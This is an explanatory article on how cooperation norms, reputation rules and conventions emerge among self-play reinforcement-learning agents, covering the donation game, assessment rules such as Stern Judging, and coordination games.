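# The emergence of social norms in self-play multi-agent learning

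## Cooperation, reputation and self-play

In multi-agent learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs, or agents, act in a shared environment and adjust their behaviour to the rewards they receive. As with animals and people, each agent gains by saving its own effort, but all of them lose when every agent does so. Human groups reduce this problem partly through social norms, which are shared standards of good and bad conduct that people uphold through reputation. Researchers who study norms in self-play ask whether learning agents can develop such a standard without being given one.

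In a simple model of reputation, a program repeatedly pairs ten agents whose behaviour is random at the start. In each meeting, an agent can help its partner at some loss to itself, or refuse. Agents can also label one another 0 or 1, and later partners see these labels. No rule specifies which conduct earns a 1, or whether a 1 is good or bad. The question is whether the agents will develop a shared idea of good conduct and help one another more because of it. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a population of this size in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, with labels that could take any value from −1 to 1. They attribute the difficulty to the lack of a fixed standard outside the learners for deciding which judgement is correct.

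Most of the vocabulary for describing how social norms emerge comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread in a population when agents copy other agents that earn more.

### The donation game

The standard model of costly help is the donation game. One agent, the donor, may pay a cost c to give another, the recipient, a benefit b that is larger than c. If the donor refuses, neither side gains or loses anything. Most papers call the two actions cooperation and defection. When both agents decide at once, each as donor to the other, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, as Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2018), in *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, note. A common choice of numbers is b = 5 and c = 1, the ratio that Xu, García and Handfield (2019), in *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics*, take as their default. An agent's payoffs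 in the two-sided game are then:

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent helps** | 4 | −1 |
| **Agent refuses** | 5 | 0 |

If the partner helps, refusing earns 5 and helping earns 4. If the partner refuses, refusing earns 0 and helping earns −1. Refusing is a dominant action because it earns more in either case, by exactly the cost of helping. Yet two refusers earn 0 each, while two helpers would earn 4 each. Learning from experience does not remove the problem. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that among learners who play the game as a single meeting, mutual refusal is the only equilibrium in which each side's action is its best reply.

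### Reciprocity, labels and action rules

Helping can benefit the helper when it affects later encounters. Under direct reciprocity, agents help those who have helped them, so an agent that refuses to help loses later help from the same partner. Whether this is enough to sustain helping depends on how much agents value later rewards. Geng and colleagues analyse learners that remember the last joint move and follow "win-stay, lose-shift". These learners help if both sides made the same move and refuse if they made different ones. This behaviour is stable if the discount factor γ, the weight of the next reward relative to the present one, exceeds c/(b − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is only 0.25.

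In a large population, two agents may rarely meet twice, so cooperation may depend on indirect reciprocity, which means helping those known to have helped others. This requires some way for agents to learn how others have behaved. In the models, a reputation label provides that information, usually by taking one of two values. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) calls these values "good" and "bad" for convenience but gives them no meaning in advance, and swapping them would not change how well the system works.

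An action rule tells an agent when to help, given the labels it sees. If the agent sees only its partner's label, four rules are possible: help everyone, refuse everyone, help the good and refuse the bad, or help the bad and refuse the good. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) call agents that help the good and refuse the bad "discriminators". Indirect reciprocity depends on them, because a good label is worth having only if others treat its holder better. If an agent also considers its own label, it faces four combinations of labels instead of two, so sixteen action rules are possible.

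### Sixteen ways to judge

An assessment rule turns a donor's conduct into the donor's new label. In its most common form the rule takes in two facts: whether the donor helped, and whether the recipient's label was good or bad. That makes four cases, each of which the rule must fill with "good" or "bad", so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Some are useless, such as the rule that calls everyone bad whatever they do. Four of the others come up again and again:

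| What the donor did | Image Scoring | Stern Judging | Simple Standing | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good partner | good | good | good | good |
| Refused a good partner | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad partner | good | bad | good | bad |
| Refused a bad partner | bad | good | good | bad |

Papers number the sixteen rules in different orders, so only the names carry over from one paper to the next.

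Image Scoring, from Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1998 work, rates helpers as good and refusers as bad, whoever the partner is. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub named Stern Judging in *Stern-Judging* (2006). They liked the rule because it is unambiguous, with one good move and one bad move in every encounter, and a single act can lose or restore a reputation. Simple Standing is more lenient and rates an agent as bad only if it refuses a good partner. It descends from the economist Robert Sugden's idea of "standing", in which everyone begins in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone else in good standing. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) shows that all four rules in the table treat conduct towards good partners alike and differ only on conduct towards bad ones.

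### Why refusing a bad partner must not cost reputation

The disagreement matters because a good label has a value that can be calculated. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) calculates it for a population of discriminators in which donor and recipient are chosen at random each round. Under the rules in the table, a label lasts until its holder next acts as donor and receives a new one. On average, the holder is a recipient once before then, and gets b if its label is good and nothing if it is bad. A good label is therefore worth b, which is 5 in the running example.

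Helping reduces a donor's payoff by 1, and a good label is worth 5. Under all four rules, a donor who meets a good partner earns the good label by helping, so it does best to help. The rules differ when the partner is bad. Under Image Scoring, refusing still saves 1 and forfeits 5, so a donor maximizing its own payoff should help bad partners too. But if donors do that, a bad label carries no penalty, and nothing restrains an agent that refuses everyone. Discriminators could restrain it only by refusing to help it, which would damage their own reputations. Under Stern Judging, refusing a bad partner saves 1 and also earns the good label. Under Simple Standing, the donor keeps a good label either way, so it does better to refuse and save the 1. Refusing also saves 1 under Shunning, but the donor gets a bad label whatever it does, so bad labels spread to any donor who meets a bad partner.

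Mistakes expose the same weakness. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, describe how this happens under Image Scoring. A discriminator that accidentally fails to help gets a bad reputation. The next discriminator to meet it refuses to help, as its action rule requires, and gets a bad reputation too. Refusals spread in this way until cooperation collapses.

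Image Scoring does work in some settings. Geng and colleagues find that discriminators are stable under it whenever γq > c/b, where q is the probability that an agent can see its partner's label. But their agents were built to always refuse bad partners and learned only how to treat good ones, so the choice that undermines the rule never arose. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) lets agents choose whom to help from their whole group. An agent can then pass over a defector and help someone else, and cooperation comes close to its maximum, whereas random pairing had produced cycles of cooperation and defection.

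### The leading eight

In papers published in 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that sustain cooperation. They let the assessment rule depend on a third fact, the donor's own label before the act. The table then has eight entries, which gives 256 possible assessment rules. Each can be combined with any of the sixteen action rules, giving 4,096 pairs, the count in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021). (Santos and colleagues give 2,080, the number left if a pair and its mirror image, with good and bad swapped, count as one.) Eight of these pairs, known as the "leading eight", keep cooperation near its maximum when errors are rare. They are also evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few agents who start to act differently earn less than the rest.

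Glynatsi and colleagues summarise what the eight norms have in common. Good agents help good partners and stay good, and anyone who refuses a good partner becomes bad. A good agent may refuse a bad partner and stay good, and a bad agent becomes good again by helping a good partner. These principles fix five of the eight entries in each norm's assessment rule. The other three all concern conduct towards bad partners and can be filled in 2³ ways, which gives the eight norms. Stern Judging and Simple Standing are among them and, as Pacheco and colleagues point out, are the only two that ignore the donor's own label. Image Scoring is not one of the eight, because it punishes justified refusal.

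The proof assumes that labels are public and that the whole population already judges by the same rule, a condition that matters a great deal for learning agents. In the model of Glynatsi and colleagues, an individual can act differently from the rest but cannot change the rule it uses to judge others. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) accordingly describes the classical question as whether a given norm resists invasion. How agents would come to share the norm is a separate question. Stability does little to answer it, because universal refusal is also stable. Where nobody helps, a good label brings no benefit, so no single agent gains by trying to earn one. The result is also weaker without public labels. According to Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, earlier analysis had shown that when each agent keeps its own, sometimes mistaken, opinion of everyone else, Simple Standing can still be stable but Stern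 Judging is not.

### Norms from above and norms from below

Pacheco and colleagues simulated competition among 64 tribes of 64 members each. The norms of winning tribes gradually displaced those of losing ones, until Stern Judging prevailed. Everyone in a tribe held the same norm at all times. The researchers explicitly left open how each member acquired it, suggesting for simplicity that some process of education was responsible.

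Researchers call a norm top-down when a designer or central authority imposes it on all agents, and bottom-up when it arises from the agents' own choices. In the top-down version of the model by Xu and colleagues, each agent chooses one of four action rules, and all agents judge by the same imposed standard. In the bottom-up version, each agent also chooses one of 16 assessment rules, which gives it 4 × 16 = 64 options. In the model by Anastassacos and colleagues, agents also condition their actions on their own label, so each has 16 × 16 = 256 options.

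Santos and colleagues observe that a norm often works from above while the behaviour it rewards develops from below, and much research on "learning with reputation" has this mixed form. Geng and colleagues, for example, report that learners can sustain all eight of the leading strategies if γ > c/b and labels are nearly always visible, and that simulated agents which began by refusing to cooperate with anyone reached each of them. The assessment rule was supplied in those simulations, so the agents learned to act under a norm, which is easier than learning the norm as well.

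### Learning from reward, and self-play

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In Q-learning, one of the simplest, the agent keeps a table with a number for every pair of situation and action: its running estimate of the total reward that will follow. If the situation is just the partner's label, the table has four entries, one each for helping and refusing a good partner and the same for a bad one. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the higher number. With a small probability ε it acts at random, to keep testing the alternatives. After each meeting it corrects the entry it used:

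Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next situation. The maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent in s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Helping immediately lowers r by the amount the helper gives up. Geng and colleagues include the agent's own label in the situation so that the γ term can credit an act with the later benefit of the good label it earned.

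A table is practical only when there are few situations. Policy-gradient methods instead use a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that takes in the situation and outputs a probability for each action. After playing for a while, the agent compares the reward that followed each action with the reward it had expected, then adjusts the weights to make actions that did better than expected more probable. A second learned function, the "critic", usually estimates the expected reward and is trained alongside the first. Song and colleagues train their agents this way, but in their system a network also produces the labels, so training on the game's rewards changes how an agent judges as well as how it acts.

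A high cooperation rate alone is weak evidence of a norm among such learners. Geng and colleagues found that Q-learners in the single-meeting game, with no labels and no memory, can settle into helping most of the time if their initial estimates are optimistic and the exploration rate ε stays below 1 − √(c/b), about 0.55 for the running example. They keep helping because they explore too little to learn that refusing is always the better action.

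In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) define self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In research on norms, the term covers any population in which all agents are the same kind of learner and learn at the same time, with no fixed partners to imitate. García and Traulsen note that the learning methods normally assume an environment whose rules stay constant, but here the environment consists largely of other agents that keep changing.

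Song and colleagues define a reputation norm as having emerged when the assessment rules that agents learned separately converge on a consistent way of evaluating others. This definition doesn't require cooperation, so ten agents that all learned to call everyone bad and refuse to cooperate with anyone would satisfy it.

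## Why a norm is hard to learn without a fixed standard

Agents that learn to judge and to act at the same time face a circular problem. Helping benefits an agent only if judges give helpers a better label and donors treat holders of that label better. But judges and donors each have little reason to do this until the other does. A simplified model, made for illustration and not taken from the literature, shows how strict this circularity is. It uses only two quantities besides the benefit b and the cost c of the donation game.

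### When helping pays

J measures how much labels depend on conduct. It is the probability that an agent receives the label 1 after helping, minus the probability that it does after refusing. D measures how much conduct depends on labels. It is the probability that a donor helps a partner labelled 1, minus the probability that it helps one labelled 0. Both range from −1 to 1. J is 0 if judges label at random, and D is 0 if donors ignore labels.

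Suppose that exactly one later donor reads each label before its holder acts again and receives a new one. Helping then raises an agent's chance of holding a 1 by J, and holding a 1 raises its chance of receiving b by D. Compared with refusing, helping changes the agent's payoff by

bJD − c

With b = 5 and c = 1, helping pays only if JD exceeds 0.2:

| J | D | Gain from helping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
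| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last row shows a population in which the judges make no mistakes but no agent uses their labels, so helping lowers an agent's payoff as much as it would without labels.

*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* derives a condition of the same form for populations close to full cooperation, where labels and help can take any value between 0 and 1. Small departures from the norm lose only if

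b/c > (1 − Aₓ) / (A_y B_y)

A_y is the sensitivity of a donor's new label to its conduct, and B_y is the sensitivity of help to the recipient's label, so they correspond to J and D. Aₓ is the share of the donor's old label that carries over into the new one. If nothing carries over, the condition becomes bA_yB_y > c. If half carries over, each act affects the label for longer, and the product only has to exceed 0.1 instead of 0.2. For all of the leading eight, A_y and B_y are 1 and Aₓ is 0, so any b larger than c is enough. But this condition describes a population that already cooperates, and learners first have to reach that state.

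Agents also need J to be high towards good partners and low towards bad ones, or donors gain nothing by discriminating between them. J towards bad partners is 0 under Simple Standing and −1 under Stern Judging. Under Image Scoring, J is 1 towards both, so donors have no reason to refuse bad partners. Agents that start with random judgements must therefore find a rule that treats good and bad partners differently, and also learn how to use the labels.

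### Why agents learn refusal first

At a random start, J and D are both close to zero. If each is 0.1, an act of help lowers the helper's reward by 1 and later raises it by 0.05 on average. Learners that respond to this difference lower their estimate of the value of helping, whatever the partner's label.

The gain from helping is bJD − c, so if either J or D is zero, raising the other leaves the gain at −c. Policy-gradient learners face the same problem because the slope of bJD with respect to J is bD, which is zero when D is zero. The gain increases only if both rise, and if they stay equal, each has to reach about 0.45 before helping brings a net gain.

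The small benefit is also hard to detect. When donors help half the time, a recipient gets either 5 or 0 with equal probability, so its reward has a standard deviation of 2.5. If an agent compares its average reward as a recipient after 5,000 acts of help with its average after 5,000 refusals, the standard error of the difference is 0.05, as large as the benefit itself. By contrast, each act of help immediately reduces the agent's reward by 1.

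Once everyone refuses to help, all agents behave the same way, so the labels can't distinguish between them. No single agent then gains by starting to help, and a judge gains nothing by starting to label carefully, because no donor reads its labels. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, in which signals are meaningless and everyone rightly ignores them. Anastassacos and colleagues describe the same sequence among Q-learners, which quickly learned to refuse unconditionally and so made reputation meaningless.

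The situation has been compared to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. It is stable for both to hunt the stag or for both to hunt hares, and which one occurs depends on what each hunter expects the other to do. A good norm turns the prisoner's dilemma into this kind of game, but the bad outcome remains possible.

The model gives a rough estimate of the tipping point. If a central authority judges perfectly, J is 1, and helping becomes worthwhile once D exceeds 0.2, which happens when more than a fifth of the agents discriminate and the rest ignore labels. With b = 5 and Stern Judging imposed centrally, Anastassacos and colleagues found that cooperation took hold when about a fifth of the agents were fixed discriminators. The match is encouraging for such a simple model, but it covers only the easier problem in which no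 agent has to learn to judge.

### Mirror conventions

If judges give helpers a 0 and refusers a 1, and donors help partners labelled 0, then J and D are both −1, their product is 1, and helping gains 4, as before. This mirror convention is the same norm with the labels exchanged. Both versions earn the same rewards, so agents from separate training runs may have learned opposite meanings for the labels.

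A mixture of conventions within one population is worse. Suppose every agent judges and discriminates perfectly, but a share m follow one convention and the rest follow its mirror image. J and D are then both 2m − 1. With a 70 to 30 split, each is 0.4, and helping lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2. Helping raises the payoff only if more than about 72% of the agents follow the same convention. At an even split, J and D are zero, as they would be if everyone acted at random, even though each agent follows a strict and sensible norm.

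Agents can fail to settle on a norm even when the assessment rule is fixed. Swapping the two labels throughout Stern Judging leaves the rule unchanged, so donors can treat either label as the good one, and the rule will support cooperation as long as they agree on which. When Anastassacos and colleagues imposed Stern Judging and gave agents an extra reward for playing well against themselves, the agents sometimes disagreed about which label was good and failed to cooperate consistently. Image Scoring avoids this ambiguity because it gives helpers a 1 whatever their partner's label.

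### No reward for judging

A label changes how later donors treat its holder, but the judge who assigns it receives no immediate reward or penalty. In the decentralised version of the game that Anastassacos and colleagues studied, a randomly chosen third agent judges each encounter, and its only rewards come from its own encounters with others. Judging well can therefore benefit the judge only through how the rest of the population behaves.

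In a large population, an agent gains very little from judging more accurately. Suppose there are ten agents and one of the other nine judges each act. If a single judge switches from random to perfect labels, the J that others face rises by about 0.11. With a hundred agents, it rises by 0.01. If this leads some agents to help more, only about one in nine of their extra acts benefits the judge in the small population, and one in 99 in the large one. If JD was already well above the threshold, the others were already helping, so the better judgement changes nothing.

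Even after agents have found a useful assessment rule, individual judges can wander away from it without losing reward. Evolutionary theorists call this neutral drift.

### Learning from partners who are also learning

In self-play, an agent learns from encounters with partners who have since changed. Anastassacos and colleagues identify two ways this harms cooperation. Early behaviour is erratic, so agents can infer little from it about the strategies others will settle on. Each agent also values its actions as if the others would stay as they are, which makes refusing to help look better than it would if the agent considered that helping could later change how others behave. In the small model, an agent weighs the cost of helping against the current J and D, even if a population of helpers would soon raise both.

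Their agents discarded stored encounters after every episode to avoid learning from outdated experience. An episode had 200 encounters among ten agents, or about 40 for each. The running estimates in the agents' tables carried over, but each correction rested on a small sample. Small samples make the earlier problem of noise harder to overcome, since even 5,000 observations of each action were too few to reveal a weak benefit. Keeping old encounters would give the agents more data, but that data would describe how their partners used to behave.

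### Private opinions drift apart

So far every agent has had one label that everyone could see. If agents instead keep private opinions of one another, a donor may refuse a partner it considers bad while an observer considers the same partner good. The observer then sees the refusal as unjustified and thinks less of the donor. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) traces the first disagreements to agents who watch different encounters or misread what they see. These lead to more disagreements, because agents who disagree about someone also judge that agent's later encounters differently.

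The effect on J depends on the assessment rule. Let d be the probability that an observer disagrees with the donor about a partner whom the donor considers good. Under Stern Judging, helping this partner earns a good opinion with probability 1 − d and refusing earns one with probability d, so J is 1 − 2d. If opinions are unrelated, d is one half and J is zero. Under Simple Standing, helping always earns a good opinion, and J is 1 − d. Under Image Scoring, J stays at 1 because observers ignore the partner. Stern Judging and Simple Standing are stable when labels are public because they take the partner's reputation into account, but this also exposes them to disagreement when opinions are private.

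Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested all of the leading eight under these conditions in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. In their simulations, agents observed 90% of other agents' encounters and mistook help for refusal, or the reverse, 5% of the time. Hilbe and colleagues first mixed 30 followers of one norm with 30 agents that always helped and 30 that always refused. Followers of Stern Judging ended up with random opinions of everyone, so they could not tell helpers from refusers. Followers of another norm, Judging, considered everyone bad.

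When agents could imitate more successful ones, with b = 5 and c = 1, five of the eight norms failed to maintain any cooperation. Agents used Simple Standing only 0.5% of the time and Stern Judging almost never. The most successful norm was Consistent Standing, under which a bad agent who meets another bad agent regains its good name by helping, rather than by refusing as in Stern Judging. Agents used Consistent Standing 89% of the time, but cooperation rarely exceeded 65%.

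Simple Standing did much better in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017), where it kept agents that always refuse below half of the population in 77% of trials, compared with 72% for Image Scoring and 9% for Stern Judging. The two studies differed in several settings, but the starting point is a likely reason for the gap. Okada's trials began with only discriminators and lasted 100 generations, whereas Hilbe and colleagues measured how often agents used each norm in the long run, which includes recovery from universal refusal. They point out that under four of the norms, including Simple Standing and Stern Judging, refusers can earn a good reputation by refusing one another, and that this becomes easier as refusers become more common. The less favourable result from Hilbe and colleagues is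 more relevant to agents that learn from scratch.

Later work has found ways to restore cooperation. *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* (2020) shows that a generous norm can keep cooperation stable under private assessment, where a norm built on justified punishment collapses. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces binary good-or-bad reputations with graded ones. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (2024) notes that gossip, or institutions that broadcast reputations, can instead bring opinions into agreement, and Hilbe and colleagues also expect communication to help. Glynatsi and colleagues call the assumption of public agreement a strong idealization, though a useful reference point.

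In these models, followers of a norm share the same assessment rule from the outset, so their opinions differ only because of mistakes and missed encounters. In self-play, agents' opinions also differ because they start with different rules. If agents also keep their opinions private, they disagree most at the start, when they need labels to become informative.

### One learner among fixed partners

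Several of these obstacles disappear if only one agent learns. *The Reciprocity Gradient*, a May 2026 paper, examines this case. The learner joins a population whose ways of acting and judging never change, so labels already have a settled meaning and the environment is stable. Donors can give any amount between 0 and 1, and the recipient then adds a number between 0 and 1 to the donor's public record. The learner must learn how much to give and which number to assign. It doesn't know in advance whether a high number is praise, and its only reward is its payoff in the game.

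One difficulty remains, which the researchers call the influence attribution problem. When the learner helps a partner, the partner's judgement changes the learner's record, and a later donor who reads the record may give more. That donor's generosity in turn affects its own record, and so how others treat it. The learner's own judgements affect its reward through even more steps. If the learner praises an agent, its reward does not change at first. A third agent may later read the praise, give more to the praised agent, gain a better record by doing so, and only then meet the learner. Every encounter adds more of these chains of effects, and the learner's reward combines them all.

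A standard learner has to infer these effects from the rewards it happens to receive. The reciprocity gradient calculates them in three steps:

1. The learner plays against its partners and records their public actions and judgements.
2. It trains small neural networks to predict how each partner gives and judges.
3. It replays the recorded meetings in a simulation, with these networks in place of the partners. Since the whole path from its own acts to its later reward now consists of differentiable functions, the chain rule of calculus gives the effect of each of its weights on that reward. The learner adjusts the weights accordingly and plays again.

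On the shortest path, the calculation multiplies b by the change in a donor's help per unit of reputation and by the change in reputation per unit of help, which gives the continuous form of the product bJD.

The main test had three agents, with b = 10 and c = 1. One of the learner's partners never gave. The other gave more when its own record and its partner's record were both good. To do well, the learner had to keep its own record good by giving, and raise the second partner's record by praising it when it gave. Helping the second partner and refusing the first would earn 2.25 per encounter under full cooperation. The new method reached 99% of that in 20 training runs, and in every run both the amounts the learner gave and its judgements depended on what it observed.

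Three standard algorithms that estimate future reward from samples reached between 69% and 80%. All of them, along with LR2, a method that builds reputation into the reward, ended with constant policies, which give the same amount and assign the same number in every situation. The paper is inconsistent about the amount given, describing it as almost no help in one place and nearly full help in another. Either way, the gap in payoff understates the difference in behaviour. An agent that helped everyone and received full help from the conditional partner would earn 2.0, because the help wasted on the permanent refuser lowers its payoff by only 0.25 per encounter.

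The comparison has some weaknesses. The new method's judging network had a learning rate 100 times that of its action network, while the paper lists only the lower rate for the standard algorithms. The three standard algorithms also trained on fewer real episodes, although one of them did no better with longer training. All three belong to a single family of algorithms with deterministic policies, so other standard methods might do better.

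Even the new method needed help when both partners followed Stern Judging and the learner only had to learn how to give. In its basic form, the method learned to discriminate in one run out of three. As the learner's behaviour settled, it met mostly partners in good standing, so its networks had no data on how others would judge conduct towards partners in bad standing. The researchers first had the learner give random amounts for 100 episodes, then froze its predictions and trained it for longer with added noise. With these changes, it succeeded in seven runs out of ten.

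In the main test, partners could meet repeatedly within an episode. When each agent could act as donor to each other agent only once per episode, the payoff fell from 99% to 79% of the reference. In most runs the learner still gave different amounts to different partners, but in every run its judgements became constant. The gradient for the judging network, which measures how strongly the learner's reward depends on its judgements, shrank to about a fifth of its size in the main test. With repeated meetings, praise for the conditional partner had made that partner more generous when it next met the learner. Good judgement had therefore raised the learner's reward largely through direct reciprocity, and without this the learner had too little incentive to judge carefully.

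A separate test supports the same conclusion. The learner had to learn only how to judge its partners. Some partners always refused, while others were conditional, meaning that their generosity depended on their own record. With one partner of each type, the learner earned 1.20 per encounter. In populations of 5 to 30 agents, where about half of the partners were conditional, it earned between 0.58 and 0.96. The researchers attribute the drop to dilution, because in a population of N agents one judge provides only 1/(N − 1) of the judgements that each partner receives. But the payoff didn't fall steadily as the population grew, so dilution may not be the only cause.

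So even when everyone else's norm is fixed, standard learners may fail to discover it, and a judge may have almost no incentive to apply it. The paper does not cover simultaneous learning, but the small model suggests why success with fixed partners may not carry over. At a random start, J and D are near zero, so even an agent that calculated bJD perfectly would conclude that it should refuse.

### Four tests for a norm

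Cooperation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared norm, so it takes several tests to show that a norm has emerged.

Agents should agree on how to label an encounter, which researchers can check by showing them the same one and comparing their labels. The definition by Song and colleagues relies on this kind of agreement, but agents that label everyone bad would also agree.

Labels should also carry information about conduct, so J should be clearly different from zero in either direction. A negative J may indicate the mirror convention. Behaviour should depend on the labels, so D should also be clearly different from zero in either direction. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) makes a similar distinction for communication between learning agents. It uses "positive signaling" for cases where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or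 does, and "positive listening" for cases where a message changes another agent's behaviour. One can occur without the other. For example, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that receivers may ignore even informative messages. To measure D properly, researchers should change a partner's label while keeping everything else the same. Otherwise an agent may seem to respond to the label when it is responding to something else, such as its memory of the partner.

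Finally, if one agent departs from the prescribed conduct while the others stay as they are, it should earn less. Without this test, researchers could conclude that a norm keeps the agents in line when they simply haven't discovered the advantage of refusing. A learner such as the one in *The Reciprocity Gradient* could serve as the deviator, because it is designed to find the most profitable response to a fixed population.

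Applied to five simple populations, the tests give different patterns:

| Population | Agents agree | Labels reflect conduct | Conduct depends on labels | Deviator loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All call everyone bad; all help everyone | yes | no | no | no |
| All judge by Image Scoring; all refuse everyone, apart from occasional random help | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Half follow a norm, half its mirror | no | no | no, on average | no |
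| All judge by Image Scoring; all discriminate | yes | yes | yes | no, helping bad partners pays |
| All judge by Stern Judging; all discriminate | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the second population a deviator that helps loses, but only because refusal is already the best reply when nobody reads the labels.

The deviation test mainly measures how agents act. An agent that keeps helping as the norm prescribes but starts judging differently will usually lose almost no reward, even in the last population. A norm can therefore pass all four tests even if the agents' rewards do nothing to keep their judgements from changing.

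## Conventions in coordination games

Agents face a much easier problem when they only need to match one another. Drivers, for example, do equally well if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and a convention is whichever of the equally good patterns the population settles on. Agents don't have to judge one another's conduct, because a mismatch immediately lowers the reward of both.

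### Which side of the road

A common version of the driving game pays each agent 4 if both choose the same side and −1 if they choose different sides. If a share p of the population drives on the left, driving on the left earns 5p − 1 on average and driving on the right earns 4 − 5p. The advantage of the left is therefore

10p − 5

The advantage of driving on the left is zero when agents are evenly split, 0.1 when 51% of them drive on the left, and 1 when 60% do. Any chance departure from an even split therefore gives agents a reason to join the larger side, and that reason gets stronger as more of them join. In the donation game, by contrast, helping lowers an agent's payoff until labels and conduct depend on each other strongly enough.

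Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, simulated 100 agents that each began on one of two sides at random. At each step two randomly chosen agents met, and each gained 1 if they matched and lost 1 if they didn't. The agents followed a rule called "highest cumulative reward", under which an agent switches sides if the other side's total payoff so far is higher than that of its current side. In 3,010 of 4,000 trials, more than 85% of the agents had settled on the same side after 800 meetings, or about 16 per agent. The other trials could still have reached agreement with more meetings. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the probability of full agreement approaches 1 as meetings continue, and that agents following this rule never leave a convention once they have all adopted it.

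### Why small differences grow

The rule compares rewards, but in this game it amounts to copying the majority. Suppose an agent has met seven drivers on the left and five on the right. Each meeting with a left-hand driver added 1 to the agent's total for the left if the agent was also on the left, and otherwise subtracted 1 from its total for the right. Either way, the left gained 1 relative to the right. Each meeting with a right-hand driver had the opposite effect. The total for the left is therefore ahead by 7 − 5 = 2, whichever sides the agent chose. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved this equivalence for any two-action coordination game of this kind.

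When agents copy the majority of a sample, a small lead grows. Suppose 55% of a large population drives on the left, and each agent meets nine others at random and then adopts the side it saw more often. The left has a majority in 62% of these samples, so 62% of the agents now drive on the left. If they forget those meetings and repeat the process, the share rises to 78%, and after a third round to 97%. A lead for the right would grow in the same way.

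Old memories slow agreement on a convention, because agents collected them when the two sides were more evenly matched. When agents in the 1997 simulations cleared their memory each time they switched sides, the number of successful trials rose from 3,010 to 3,298. Agents did best when they kept only memories from the population's latest 2n to 3n meetings, where n is the number of agents. With a window of 3n, all agents agreed within 3n log n meetings. No rule based only on an agent's own experience can do much better, because an agent that starts on the losing side must take part in at least one meeting before it can change, and it takes on the order of n log n random meetings to draw every agent at least once.

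More options slowed agreement, but not drastically. The number of possible conventions had to more than quadruple to halve the number of successful trials. Researchers now study coordination with many options in naming games among language models, where two agents succeed if they produce the same name.

### Reinforcement learners on the road

Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, found that reinforcement learners converged on one convention even when each agent learned only from its own meetings with changing partners drawn from the whole population. Most earlier work on learning in games had paired an agent with the same opponent throughout, which gives it time to adapt to that opponent.

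A follow-up, *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008), gives a better idea of how fast norms emerge. It placed 225 agents on a 15 by 15 grid, used the payoffs of 4 and −1, and counted a norm as established once the average payoff reached 3.5, compared with 1.5 for random driving. This criterion is strict because Q-learners that choose at random 10% of the time can average only about 3.53, even if they all prefer the same side.

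Q-learners reached the threshold in about 100 rounds, with each agent playing at least once per round. Agents using WoLF, which makes them learn faster when they are doing badly, needed about 1,000. Fictitious play, in which an agent counts its partners' past actions and chooses the best reply, took about 50,000. This last figure is hard to explain, because the best reply to those counts is the side seen more often, and choosing that side worked quickly in the 1997 simulations. The time to convergence evidently depends a good deal on details of the learning rule.

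Agents also agreed sooner when they met only their four nearest neighbours, because neighbours met more often and influenced one another more strongly. The researchers had thought that small neighbourhoods might delay agreement by producing local patches with different norms.

Nothing in the payoffs favours either side of the road, and over many runs left and right won about equally often. The outcome depended on early chance events, as with mirror conventions in reputation games. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, report that in the original study two groups that rarely met could settle on different sides. They also added a few agents that always drove on the right. One such agent among the 225 did not change the speed of convergence, but two or more increased it.

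### The lever game

An arbitrary convention works well inside the population that developed it, but it can fail when agents from separate populations meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a payoff of 1, and the tenth has a payoff of 0.9.

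Two agents that train together soon agree on one of the nine better levers and score 1. Each pair settles on its lever by chance, so if one agent from each of two separately trained pairs then play together, they match one time in nine. Their average score is 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the worse lever, but ordinary self-play never leads to that choice because training partners score more by agreeing on a better lever.

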